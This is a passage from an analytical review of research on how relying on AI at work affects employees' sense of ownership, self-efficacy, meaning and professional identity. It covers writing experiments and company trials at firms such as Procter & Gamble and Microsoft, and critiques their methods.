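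The percentages also describe a change in motivation, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that AI left people worse off. Suppose two employees would normally rate their interest in writing emails at 5 out of 7. One writes two emails alone and rates both 5. The other enjoys having AI's help with the first email and rates it 5.6, then writes the second alone and rates it 5. The second employee's rating has dropped by 11%, but only to the same level as the first's. We could conclude that AI left people worse off only if their later ratings were lower than those of people who never used it.

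### Drafting first or copying

Wu and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. In *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) also compared two ways of using it. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting data. The 269 participants, all professionals in human resources, communications and management, each did a writing task similar to their daily work. One group wrote without AI, one copied and pasted what the AI produced, and one wrote a draft and then used AI to refine it.

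For example, a human resources manager might have to tell staff about a new parental leave rule. In the copying group, the manager would ask the AI for a notice and paste in the result. In the drafting group, the manager would decide what staff most needed to know, write a rough draft and ask the AI to tidy it. The two notices might look much the same.

Everyone then wrote a second text without AI and answered the same questions. The session took 20 to 30 minutes. The table compares the copying group with the people who wrote both texts alone, as reported in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*.

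| Rating | After copying AI text | After then writing unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | Nearly 20% lower | No lasting fall reported |
| Self-efficacy | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Meaning of the work | Nearly 10% lower | Still lower |
| Enjoyment | Higher (gains of up to 29% across this rating and the next) | Large drop |
| Satisfaction with the result | Higher | 21% lower |

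People who drafted first felt about as much ownership, self-efficacy and meaning as those who wrote alone. Drafting first also protected them against the later drop in satisfaction.

Participants' sense of ownership probably recovered because they wrote the second text themselves. The lasting loss of self-efficacy is more worrying, since the question was about confidence in working without AI and people had just done so. But by the end of the session, those who wrote alone had practiced on two texts and the copiers on only one, so some of the gap may come from the writers gaining confidence rather than the copiers losing it. Penn State suggests that people cannot easily undo the damage by going back to manual work, but one more text written a few minutes later is limited evidence for that.

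The good result for drafting first is also less certain than it seems. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 90 people. An experiment with groups that small would fail to detect a true loss of 0.2 standard deviations about three times in four. Drafting first clearly did much less harm than copying, but it may still have slightly reduced people's sense of ownership.

### Why copying feels good at first

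The copiers' enjoyment and satisfaction rose and then fell. Yidan Yin, one of the researchers, attributes the rise to people finishing the task well with little effort. They were then reluctant to do the next one by hand. Yin adds that people feel that they are not needed when they see an AI do a task well.

Satisfaction with the result may also have fallen because people compared their unaided work with the AI's. The human resources manager has just handed in a fluent notice and now has to write one alone, under the same time pressure. The new notice will probably be rougher, and the manager can easily compare it with the AI's version. A manager who had written both notices alone would not have that comparison to make. The dissatisfaction might therefore be an accurate judgement of the text, and only weak evidence of how the manager feels about the job.

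Yin's point about not being needed resembles Gans's argument that a capable machine makes people's work less meaningful merely by existing. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that this is the main cause here, because the people who drafted first also watched an AI improve their work in seconds, yet they reported no clear loss of meaning. The comparison is imperfect because they did not see the AI write the whole text, but it suggests that what people did themselves mattered more than what they learned about the AI's abilities.

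Copying is tempting because employees who copy work faster, like the task more and are happier with the result. A manager who surveyed them that afternoon would see a success and might easily miss the harm, which appears when they have to write something without help.

Lee and colleagues also surveyed 270 people about their real work and found similar patterns in tasks other than writing. This makes it less likely that the results depend on the particular tasks in the experiment, but the survey can't establish cause, since people who already find their work pointless may be more likely to paste in whatever the AI gives them. A larger survey has the same weakness. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports that Middlesex University researchers questioned 1,923 volunteers in Canada and the United States, of whom six in ten said that AI "did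 most of the thinking". Those who challenged its answers or added their own research felt more confident and kept a greater sense of authorship, but confident people may also be readier to challenge a chatbot.

### Approving a story or shaping it

Writing a draft involves coming up with ideas, ordering them and putting them into words, and an employer could give AI only some of these steps. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested such divisions of labour with 285 students at the University of Georgia. Each student wrote a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. For the story with AI, students were randomly assigned to one of three divisions of labour.

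| Design | Ideas and outline | Drafting and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Human Confirmation | AI, with the student approving | AI, with the student approving |
| Human Creativity | Student alone | AI, with the student approving |
| Copilot | Student and AI together | Student and AI together |

The students followed these rules strictly, at least nominally. Those in Human Confirmation could type prompts and reject the AI's output, but the instructions told them not to offer their own ideas at any stage.

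The three designs took about the same time in total, by the students' own estimates. Stories took 36% less time with AI than without, though practice may explain part of the saving, since everyone wrote unaided first. If the whole task takes no longer, employers might be more willing to let staff do the first part, including the hospital administrator who refused to give up a 15% gain in speed for manual practice.

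Students who only approved the AI's work were less satisfied with the process than the other two groups, and found it less flexible and less effective. They were also less satisfied with the AI's help, even though they credited it with more of the story. In essays written afterwards, they expressed less pride in what they had handed in, and one described feeling "super removed from the content of the story". Explicit complaints about losing authorship or a personal voice did not differ clearly between the groups.

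The satisfaction result weakens when the analysis takes the first day into account. A difference-in-differences analysis compares how much ratings changed in each group, which allows for students who were harder to please from the start. The clearest change within any group was under Human Confirmation, where the rating for flexibility fell from 5.10 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. The other groups showed no comparable fall. However, when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the changes between groups, the differences were negative but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Students rated their satisfaction with the AI only on the second day, so that question can't be analyzed this way.

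That leaves the comparison between the groups on the second day, which is fair because the assignment was random. It favours both designs that gave students a creative part. But the stricter test did not confirm that approving AI output makes people less satisfied, so the study is not proof of that claim.

The evidence on quality is somewhat firmer. Four people rated each story, and in the same kind of analysis the change in overall quality was 0.43 points worse under Human Confirmation than under Copilot. The gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity, 0.27 points, was not quite significant. Students who had written well on their own also did worse under Human Confirmation than under the other designs. If this holds at work, reducing a job to approving drafts will waste the most skill among the most skilled employees, who are probably the ones whose professional identity depends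 on that skill.

ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and students called its stories "generic" and "flat". Hosanagar and Ahn expect newer models to change the speed and quality results more than the satisfaction results, because they think people will still want a creative part in the work. That is plausible, but some of the dissatisfaction may have come from having to approve a bad story. The professionals who copied AI text in Lee's experiment were more satisfied with the result than people who wrote alone, at least until the next task.

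The two findings are compatible because the studies examined different things. Lee and colleagues asked about the outcome of a routine work text and compared copying with writing alone. Hosanagar and Ahn asked mainly about the process of writing a story and compared three ways of using AI. A manager may be glad just to have finished a notice about parental leave, while a student who has spent up to 105 minutes on a story may want to have contributed to it.

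### From owning an article to feeling like a journalist

In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) measured creative role identity, the extent to which people identified with a role while performing it. This is closer to identity than ownership or satisfaction is. They asked 400 adults in the United Kingdom to act as journalists and write a short article on a website made to look like a newsroom's. Half of the topics were serious (such as a shortage of teachers) and half were trivial (such as pineapple on pizza).

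In one version, which the researchers call augmentation, participants wrote the article themselves, and the AI, GPT-4o Mini, could then revise it. If someone entered only keywords, the AI asked for a rough draft of around 100 words. In the other, called automation, participants supplied a title, some keywords and a length, and the AI wrote a draft for them to edit.

Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I found myself thinking like a journalist" from 1 to 7. Those who had written first averaged 5.14 for role identity, compared with 4.37 for those who had edited the AI's draft. For ownership, the averages were 5.45 and 3.97, a gap about twice as large.

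Zwingmann and colleagues then tested whether ownership explained the difference in identity. For the trivial topic, writing first raised ownership by 1.52 points. Each additional point of ownership went with 0.66 points more role identity. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the difference that runs through ownership:

1.52 × 0.66 ≈ 1.00

For the serious topic, the effect through ownership was 0.93. The effects for both topics are larger than the total difference in role identity (0.77), so ownership accounts for all of that difference in this model, and no significant effect remains through any other route. The topic made no significant difference, which the researchers had not expected.

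This is the most direct evidence so far that the division of labour affects identity, but only the first step, from writing first to ownership, was tested experimentally. Who wrote first was randomly assigned, so writing first did raise ownership. The experiment did not manipulate ownership itself, and participants answered the questions about ownership and identity in the same sitting. Someone who enjoyed playing the journalist may have felt for that reason that the article was theirs. The two scales also overlap, since both cover pride, one in the article and the other in the role.

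The experiment had no group that wrote without AI, so it can't show whether writing first kept people's sense of being a journalist intact or only reduced it less. The participants were also playing the role of a journalist, for a median of 11 minutes. Working journalists already have a view of what journalists do, and might object to editing an AI's draft more strongly than the participants did, or be little affected by one more unusual assignment.

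### Directing the AI and writing the text

According to research on ownership, people come to feel that something is their own by controlling it, knowing it closely and putting something of themselves into it. A person who writes a draft does all three. But people increasingly work with AI by telling it what to do next, which gives them control without much writing.

Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested whether that control is enough. Their 800 participants had 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for a negotiation with a militia member who controlled access to a refugee camp. They worked without AI, with a chatbot, with an analysis the AI had completed in advance, or with an empty outline that the AI filled in as they decided what to pursue. The models were from the GPT-5.6 family, so the results do not depend on an outdated tool.

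With AI, participants' preparation covered slightly more of the material that a good answer should include, by 3.65 percentage points. All four groups felt about equally in control, averaging 5.04 to 5.12 out of 7, but participants with AI felt less ownership of the result, by 0.42 standard deviations. The two groups with an outline felt less ownership than the group with a plain chatbot. Whether people directed the analysis themselves or received it complete made no detectable difference.

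People can evidently feel in charge of a process without feeling that the product is theirs. An engineer who specifies a change and steers a coding agent through it is in much the same position as someone directing the AI to fill in the outline. Giving that engineer more control over the agent may have other benefits, but this experiment suggests it will not restore the feeling of having written the code.

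More than half of the people who entered the study were not in the analysis, and completion rates ranged from 45% to 55% between groups. If people dropped out because they disliked a tool, the remaining ratings of that tool would be too favorable. Dropout does not obviously explain the loss of ownership, because the chatbot group had the highest completion rate and still felt less ownership than people without AI, but it does make the exact sizes of the effects less reliable.

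People's sense of ownership seems to depend more on who writes the text than on who plans it. In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays, some of them with AI help at one particular stage. Help at any stage reduced ownership, but planning help reduced it only minimally and drafting help reduced it most. The AI contributed more ideas when it wrote a draft from a person's own outline than when it helped with the plan. Whoever turns an outline into prose makes many small decisions about what to claim and what to leave out.

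This qualifies the good results for Human Creativity, in which students wrote the outline and the AI did the rest. Those students were more satisfied than students who had contributed almost nothing, which is a low standard. Writers may feel much less ownership under this arrangement than when they write unaided. Gero and colleagues also found that essays improved as the AI contributed more, so an employer may have to choose between a slightly better text and an author who feels responsible for it.

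Wu and colleagues advise managers to have AI outline a performance review and then fill in the outline themselves with their own insights. This seems compatible with Lee's finding even though the AI goes first, because an outline is a plan, and Gero's results suggest that people lose little by getting help with planning. The advice would be worse if managers took it to mean letting AI write the review and then personalising it.

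It is hard to tell whether the order of the work matters in itself or only because whoever goes first usually does more. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) found that people felt less ownership of an essay, and took less pride in it, when ChatGPT did the main writing than when they did. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing aid for people who offer mental health support online, argues that order matters more than the amount each side contributes. One user who felt the work was split "50-50" was most comfortable writing first. Two others felt they were just cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them would have preferred the reverse order. But these are a few people's impressions, and in most experiments the AI contributes more when it goes first. A better test would hold the amount of AI text constant and vary only the order.

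Some people feel they own an AI-written text once they have rewritten it. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), an attorney with a solo practice explained, "I rewrite all communication generated by AI so I own it". An engineer attributed the difference in ownership between two tasks to the strength of the initial vision and how much work existed before the tool was used. A postdoctoral researcher felt more ownership of a robotics task done out of interest than of a conference website done out of duty. This last explanation is unrelated to who wrote what, so a rule that people draft first would not change it.

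### What this means for job redesign

Ranjit and colleagues suggest that the tasks workers associate with agency or happiness may be more exposed to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly do them or greatly speed them up. They estimated exposure from patents. Tasks that depend on relationships, emotional awareness and meeting in person were less exposed. This is a reason to doubt that AI will, by itself, take the tedious tasks and leave people the interesting ones, which is the division of work usually advised.

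Workers rated 171 tasks they knew well, and GPT-4o, prompted to answer as a worker in each occupation, rated 10,131. The comparison of exposed and less exposed tasks used about 5,500 of the model's ratings. These ratings are only guesses at what workers would say, but when Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, six of the seven differences remained, including those for agency and happiness. The exception was whether a task requires new ideas or creativity, so the claim that creative tasks are especially exposed to AI is less secure.

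If AI can do the parts of a job that people like, an employer who automates whatever is easiest may remove the wrong parts. The experiments suggest that job redesign can also work by splitting a single task between the employee and AI. For example, a communications officer can write a press release and have AI check the tone, shorten it and produce the version for social media.

Ranjit and colleagues propose software that would encourage this. It would keep AI suggestions off until the worker had entered at least a rough sketch, let people turn AI on or off for each stage, and include a checkbox for "I want to do this part myself". In their example, a marketing specialist using the original tool gives a short prompt and gets back a full campaign to edit. With the redesigned tool, the specialist would first enter two or three key ideas, then get several headlines or outlines to choose from,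 and accept or reject the text piece by piece.

The tick box seems the best of these ideas, because people differ in which parts of their work they care about. Asking for two or three ideas before the model drafts is probably too little. It resembles the setup where Gero's participants lost the most ownership, and busy specialists would soon learn to enter a few words and leave the writing to the model. The evidence supports having people write a proper draft themselves, at least for the texts that matter to them.

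That would take time, and employees don't need to feel like the author of every text. Hosanagar and Ahn suggest that just approving AI output may suit routine work that gives no satisfaction. An employer could ask staff which few kinds of text they want to be known for, leave the drafting of those to them, and use AI to draft routine text such as meeting notes.

Ranjit and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how the order of work affects joy, ownership and the long-term growth of skills. Lee's and Zwingmann's experiments partly answer this for ownership, but only over a few minutes. They did not measure skill growth, which was the main reason for junior engineers at SoftCloud to limit their use of ChatGPT.

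### From feelings about a task to professional identity

People in these experiments reported how they felt about something they had written, usually minutes earlier. One could reasonably object that nobody's professional identity changes in half an hour. Zwingmann and colleagues distinguish role identity, which depends on the situation, from professional identity, which is more stable, and they recommend studying professional identity over time in real organizations.

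Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, similarly distinguish the meaning of a task from the meaning of work. Someone can find a weekly report pointless and still find their job worthwhile. The paper also answers part of the objection by citing earlier experiments in which researchers told some participants that their work would be useful and others that nobody would use it. People tried harder when the task seemed to matter, and sometimes accepted less pay for it. Feelings about a short task can therefore change behaviour, though this doesn't show that they change how people see themselves.

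Ownership may also affect what people do after the session ends. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals written by AI, and that this loss was largest among people with low self-efficacy. Ownership predicted whether people later began to act on the goals. That link was correlational, and people who meant to pursue a goal anyway may also have felt more attached to it.

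It is unclear whether repeated use strengthens or weakens these feelings. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the gain had disappeared after two weeks. A loss of ownership could fade in the same way as people get used to the tool. But Brookings points out that even small effects could add up if workers encounter AI-generated output often. Someone who pastes in AI text five times a day also gets less practice, which gives them more reason to doubt their ability.

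People's attachment to their job may influence which of these happens. In Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues' *Beyond Performance* (2026), a conference poster on 408 people, AI use reduced meaning and ownership, but less so among those with high job satisfaction. However, people who love their work also have more to lose if AI later takes over a large part of it.

The experiments assigned people a way of using the tool, whereas employees usually choose their own. Lee and colleagues told one group to draft first. An employee short of time usually gets no such instruction, and copying is quicker and, at the time, more enjoyable. The dosimetrist at Hospital Alpha was free to make several plans by hand and gradually made fewer. A rule to draft first might therefore protect people in an experiment but fail in an office because employees stop following it.

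A proper test would ask one group of employees to draft first and another to start from AI text, on their real work for several months. Researchers would check what employees actually did and measure identity threat with statements like those George and colleagues wrote for teachers. The test would have to take place inside companies, where large randomized trials are already possible. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports one with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, who worked on real product problems with or without AI.

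## Trials of AI tools inside companies

Procter & Gamble randomly chose which employees worked with AI. Three other trials also gave a tool to randomly chosen employees, to use in their normal jobs. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an assistant customized with the internal knowledge of a European technology services firm. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at a technology consulting firm in China, where half of the participating employees received ChatGPT accounts. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers office workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot in the programs they already used.

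Together, these trials are the best evidence that AI need not diminish professionals, but the evidence is indirect because none of them reports a measure of professional identity.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Closest measure to identity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | 791 | One day | Emotions, and confidence in the result | How people see their profession |
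| Büchsenschuss and colleagues | 316 | Three months | Ties with colleagues who share knowledge | How people see themselves |
| Sun and colleagues | 250 | Eight days | Supervisors' ratings of creativity | Whether employees felt the ideas were their own |
| Dillon and colleagues | 7,137 | Six months | Time spent on email, meetings and documents | What people thought of the change |

### A day of product development at Procter & Gamble

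Between May and July 2024, employees took part in one-day online workshops to develop ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care and grooming. The company promised to present the best proposals to the units' leaders. Of the 791 people in the analysis, 154 worked alone without AI and 155 alone with it. The rest formed 115 pairs without AI and 126 pairs with it, each with one specialist from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. The AI tool was built on GPT-4, and those who had it received an hour's training in prompting it.

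Experts rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

Participants also rated their emotions before and after the task. Combined ratings of enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose by 0.46 standard deviations more among people working alone with AI than among those working alone without it, so a typical AI user had a bigger rise than roughly two thirds of the comparison group. Compared with the same group, the rise was 0.64 standard deviations larger for pairs with AI and 0.27 larger for pairs without it. Anxiety, frustration and distress fell by about 0.23 standard deviations more in both AI groups, but the result for pairs was no longer significant after adjustment for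 factors such as seniority and earlier AI use.

These are encouraging results from experienced professionals doing realistic work, but they call for caution for two reasons. First, people had signed up for the workshop as part of a company programme to learn about generative AI, and nobody told them that there were several versions of the day. Those who spent it without AI may have been disappointed simply because they had expected to use it. Second, the good feelings may not last. In Lee's experiment, the enjoyment of copying AI text faded once people had to write alone. At Procter & Gamble, more than three quarters of many AI users' final text came from the AI, but the researchers did not then give them a task without it or ask whether people felt that the proposals were their own.

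Right after submitting their work, AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to expect their proposal to be among the best tenth, even though AI had improved the proposals. This was the trial's closest measure of a sense of competence. AI users may have credited the AI rather than themselves. They may also have assumed that everyone else had the same tool, so a good proposal would not stand out. The question was about one proposal on one day, so it is weak evidence of lower self-efficacy, but it shows that people can feel enthusiastic about working with AI without feeling more confident in the result.

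AI may also have weakened people's judgement a little. Everyone wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, and participants with AI about 37%. AI users still ended up with better ideas because all five of their ideas were better.

Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute during the study, and one of the researchers had earlier been a paid consultant to the company. But the company doesn't sell AI and would gain little from making it look good.

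### Whether a blurred boundary frees specialists or devalues them

The experts also scored each proposal for how technical it was. Among people working alone without AI, R&D specialists proposed more technical solutions and commercial specialists more market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared among those working alone with AI. For example, a chemist asked to improve a toothpaste might normally suggest a new ingredient, and a marketer a new way of selling it. With AI, each might suggest some of both. The quality ratings did not depend on how technical a proposal was, so neither group did worse by proposing ideas outside its specialty.

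A specialist could find this liberating. Executives at the company complained that the two sides had different cultures and were hard to get into a meeting together. A chemist with AI can work out whether an idea would sell before asking anyone, and bring a stronger case to the meeting.

But the marketer can now use AI to cover the chemistry, too. If each specialist can produce what used to take both, neither is as distinctive as before. The same loss bothered the designers whose clients arrived with an AI-made design. It is also unclear how much the specialists' own thinking broadened. AI-assisted proposals resembled one another more than the others did, and much of their text came from the model, so a chemist's proposal may have been balanced because the AI wrote it that way.

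*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that AI can substitute for expertise, but its trial gives experienced product developers no particular reason to fear that AI helps outsiders catch up with them. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as pairs without AI that included someone who did such work regularly. However, expertise seems to have made little difference to begin with. When people worked alone without AI, those who regularly developed products scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher than those who did not. The regular developers also gained slightly more from AI (0.43 standard deviations against 0.32).

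*The GenAI Wall Effect* describes an experiment at a large British firm that compared web analysts with people from other occupations on the analysts' core tasks, including planning and writing articles. According to Fortune (2026), AI largely closed the gap in planning. Marketing specialists with AI also wrote articles about as good as the analysts', but technology specialists with the same tools did not. Colleagues in neighbouring occupations thus seem able to come quite close to an expert's work with AI, while those who know least about it seem least likely to match it. AI helped outsiders most with planning, which is less reassuring because many professionals, including most of the designers in Dowsett's study, see coming up with ideas as the core of their expertise.

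What the employer wants also affects whether specialists lose standing. At Procter & Gamble, proposals from pairs with AI were on average no better than those from individuals with AI, so a company satisfied with good average proposals could save money by splitting up the pairs. But about 15% of the pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI and 6% of individuals without it. The difference between the two AI groups was not quite statistically significant. If it is real, a company looking for a few outstanding ideas has good reason to keep both specialists.

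Some employers may reason differently. Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, in a 2026 article in *Management Science*, describe a systematic fall in firms' demand for skills that generative AI can cover. Their evidence is about which skills firms want, and a specialist already in a job could still keep the respect of colleagues. But an employee whose main skill no longer interests employers has reason to feel devalued. Once others can do the basics of a specialist's work, the blurred boundary probably frees specialists who can offer more and devalues those who were needed mainly for the basics.

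### An assistant that made specialists more sought after

The trial by Büchsenschuss and colleagues is the best evidence that AI can raise specialists' standing. In the trial, 316 employees in 42 teams either used a customized AI assistant for three months or worked as usual. The specialists were technical support staff with deep knowledge of their field, and the generalists were sales staff who combined different kinds of knowledge.

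Employees with the assistant became more central in two networks, one for working together and one for sharing knowledge. The published abstracts give no figures, but a summary of the paper, HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, reports that these employees gained about 7.8 working relationships on average, compared with 1.1 in the other group, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing ties, compared with 0.8. Specialists gained more than generalists in the knowledge network. Generalists gained more in productivity, each taking on about 3.6 more projects, an increase roughly 2.5 projects larger than the specialists'.

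Employees can be central because many colleagues ask them for advice or because they ask many colleagues for it, but only the first is a sign of standing. According to HCL Review, specialists gained most in being asked for advice. The opposite happened to the loan consultant, whom branch managers stopped asking for an opinion.

At Anthropic, employees had begun to ask Claude the questions they used to ask one another, so it is not obvious why an assistant would send people to their colleagues. One possible explanation is that company knowledge can be traced to the people it came from. For example, a salesperson who asks the assistant why a customer's installation failed might get a summary of an old support case. The salesperson then knows enough to ask a sensible question and can see which technician solved the problem. Without the assistant, they might never have found the technician, and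 an ordinary chatbot would have given them general advice about installations.

The trial can show that the assistant increased the number of ties between employees, but the explanations for the increase remain theories. One version of the paper proposes that the assistant acts as a translator that makes collaboration easier. A revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, instead proposes that it frees up time for collaboration. Both versions also propose that it makes each person more valuable as a source of knowledge.

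The two versions also differ on whether the researchers assigned the assistant to whole teams or to individual team members. If they assigned it to teams, they compared 42 teams rather than 316 employees, and the results are less precise than the larger number suggests. If they assigned it to individuals, people with the assistant worked alongside people without it, and may have become popular partly because they had a tool their colleagues wanted. Such popularity would be a poor basis for a specialist's standing, and it would disappear once everyone had the tool.

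More questions from colleagues can also burden specialists. HCL Review warns that they may become bottlenecks, with too little time for their own difficult work, which is often the part they are proudest of. The generalists finished more projects, but a salesperson who took pride in always knowing whom to ask may find that the assistant can also identify the right person. Neither the abstracts nor the summary reports how employees felt about their role. The closest finding is that those with the assistant became more satisfied with their access to knowledge.

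### Creativity at a consulting firm

In August 2023, Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT accounts to a randomly chosen group from 250 employees without management duties. Eight days later, supervisors rated how creative each of the 250 had been that week. On a scale from 1 to 5, employees with ChatGPT averaged 4.14 and the others 3.05. Consultants are paid in large part for creative work, so a better reputation for it could well support their professional identity.

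A gap of 1.25 standard deviations after eight days is hard to believe. It is more than three times the effect of AI on quality at Procter & Gamble. The supervisors did not know about the experiment, but they might have noticed who was suddenly working faster and rated those people higher on everything. Two outside raters judged each employee's written answer to a question about privacy at work and found a much smaller difference, about a third of a standard deviation for both novelty and usefulness. The difference in usefulness was not significant after controlling for other characteristics of the employees and their jobs. Employees with an account could also have used ChatGPT to write the answer, in which case the raters were partly judging ChatGPT's work.

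ChatGPT helped people who plan their work, check whether their approach is working and change it if not. The researchers call these habits metacognitive strategies. Employees who reported frequent use of these strategies said ChatGPT gave them better access to useful information and more freedom to switch tasks or take a mental break, a gain of about one point on the five-point scale. Among those who seldom used the strategies, the gain was about a quarter of a point and not statistically significant. Employees with more of these resources were also rated as more creative, so the finding concerns creativity only indirectly. Employees described their habits after the week with ChatGPT, so using it might have influenced their answers. The researchers also had not registered their plan in advance.

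The firm told employees who received ChatGPT that it was there to assist them, not to replace them. This was sensible, but it means the trial tested the tool together with a reassurance that the other group did not need. The results might have been worse at a firm that handed out accounts while announcing layoffs.

Sun and colleagues asked about job insecurity, intrinsic motivation and employees' confidence in their own creativity. They used the answers mainly to check whether these factors could explain the effect on creativity, rather than to find out whether AI makes people less secure or less confident. An employer running a similar trial could use the same questions to measure those effects too, at almost no extra cost.

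### Less email, the same job

The Copilot trial is by far the largest of the four. Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, followed 7,137 employees between September 2023 and October 2024, using records from the company's software rather than self-reports. Participants had spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, and those who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours less.

That average includes many people who hardly used the tool. To estimate the effect on regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers divided the average saving by the share of people whom the offer turned into regular users. Their results imply that this share was about 36%:

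1.29 hours ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6 hours

This is 31% of the time people had spent on email. The calculation assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they saved a little, the true figure for regular users is somewhat lower. Regular users also gained about four hours a week in blocks of at least half an hour without email, and did less email outside working hours.

Little else changed. People used Copilot most often in video meetings, to summarise what others had said, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. The only thing they did differently in meetings was to arrive late or leave early slightly more often. They did not become the main author of more documents, which suggests that they had not taken on new responsibilities. However, people finished documents they worked on together about 25% sooner when the main author used Copilot regularly. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people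 changed what they could change alone. Anyone can decide how to handle their inbox or when to leave a meeting, but shortening a weekly meeting needs everyone's agreement.

Most employees do not define themselves by email, so a tool that only reduces the time they spend on it is unlikely to threaten their professional identity, and may even give them more time for the work they are proud of. But this depends on what the tool was good at in 2023 and on employees being free to decide when to use it. The trial does not show that professionals keep their sense of identity when AI takes over their main task, as coding agents have done for some engineers.

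The trial also suggests that better jobs require deliberate job redesign. Suppose Copilot saves the loan consultant four hours a week. The consultant could spend them on difficult loans, but only if the bank passes on more of those and gives the routine ones to someone else. Otherwise, more of the same work may fill the time. Employees' firm predicted their Copilot use better than their industry or earlier work habits did. On average, employees used it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. Training or management may explain the difference, but the researchers had no data on either.

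None of the firms tested a redesigned job against an unchanged one, so the trial cannot show that redesign works. The typical participant also had only one close colleague with access to the tool, and even in the teams with the most access, only 37% of close colleagues had it. Work might change more when a whole department uses AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT Enterprise records up to March 2026 and found that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows. Many employers therefore still have time to decide, before habits set in, which parts of a job the tool should take over.

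### The disowned paper on materials scientists

The well-known paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) is not reliable evidence about how AI affects productivity or job satisfaction. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in it that an AI tool made materials scientists at a large company more productive but less happy with their work. MIT disowned the paper in 2025, saying that it had no confidence in the data or the research.

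The paper is easy to come across because other researchers had already cited it. A version of Dillon and colleagues' paper dated May 6, 2025 lists it among the early studies of generative AI in real workplaces. Their results do not depend on it, but an article or training course that relies on it to claim that AI makes experts unhappy no longer has support for that claim.

The claim could still be true. Designers and cancer clinicians have described similar losses in interviews, and those accounts are no less reliable than before.

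## How threatened employees respond, and attempts to help them adapt

### Avoiding AI

An employee who feels threatened by AI may not use it. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* (Pye, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a survey of 201 psychology staff of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) between March and July 2025. About a third were fully qualified and most of the others were trainees. Of the 201, 41% never used generative AI in their clinical role, but only 14% never used it in their private lives.

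The survey measured threats to professional capabilities, such as control over clinical decisions, and threats to a person's sense of self. It also measured whether people intended to use AI if they had access and permission, so that those whose workplace banned it would not be counted as reluctant. Staff who felt more threatened were less willing to use AI. Among people who found AI equally useful and easy to use, and whose colleagues encouraged it equally, those who scored one standard deviation higher on threat to capabilities scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on intention to use it. For threat to the self, the difference was 0.16.

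Yet adding either kind of threat to the statistical model raised the explained variance in intention only from 78.3% to 78.7%. Explained variance is the share of the differences between people that a model accounts for. Suppose you had to guess each person's intention on the five-point scale. If you guessed the average for everyone, you would typically be wrong by about 1.25 points. If you also knew how useful and easy each person found AI and what their colleagues thought of it, your typical error would fall to

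1.25 × √(1 − 0.783) ≈ 0.582

Knowing how threatened each person felt would reduce it to

1.25 × √(1 − 0.787) ≈ 0.577

That improvement, about 0.005 points, is too small to notice. Adding threat did not improve the model's predictions of how often people used AI in clinical work.

The 0.4 percentage points are only what threat adds to the other variables in the model, so its full influence may be larger. Feeling threatened may lead a psychologist to judge AI less useful, and that effect would then appear in the model as an effect of usefulness. There was also little left to explain, because the questions about usefulness and intention measured nearly the same thing, with an estimated correlation of 0.88.

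Threat plays a somewhat larger part in the staff's own explanations. Of the 146 people who said why they did not use AI, 70 had ethical concerns, mostly about confidentiality, and 36 gave reasons that Pye and colleagues classed as threats to professional identity. Some of these 36 felt that using AI would be cheating, or that it endangered the human side of therapy. The most common worry, which 21 people mentioned, was losing clinical skills. Pye and colleagues acknowledge that this worry may be sensible rather than defensive. A trainee who writes up sessions by hand to learn to think about patients has much the same reason for avoiding AI as the junior engineers at SoftCloud, and an employer would be wrong to treat it as resistance.

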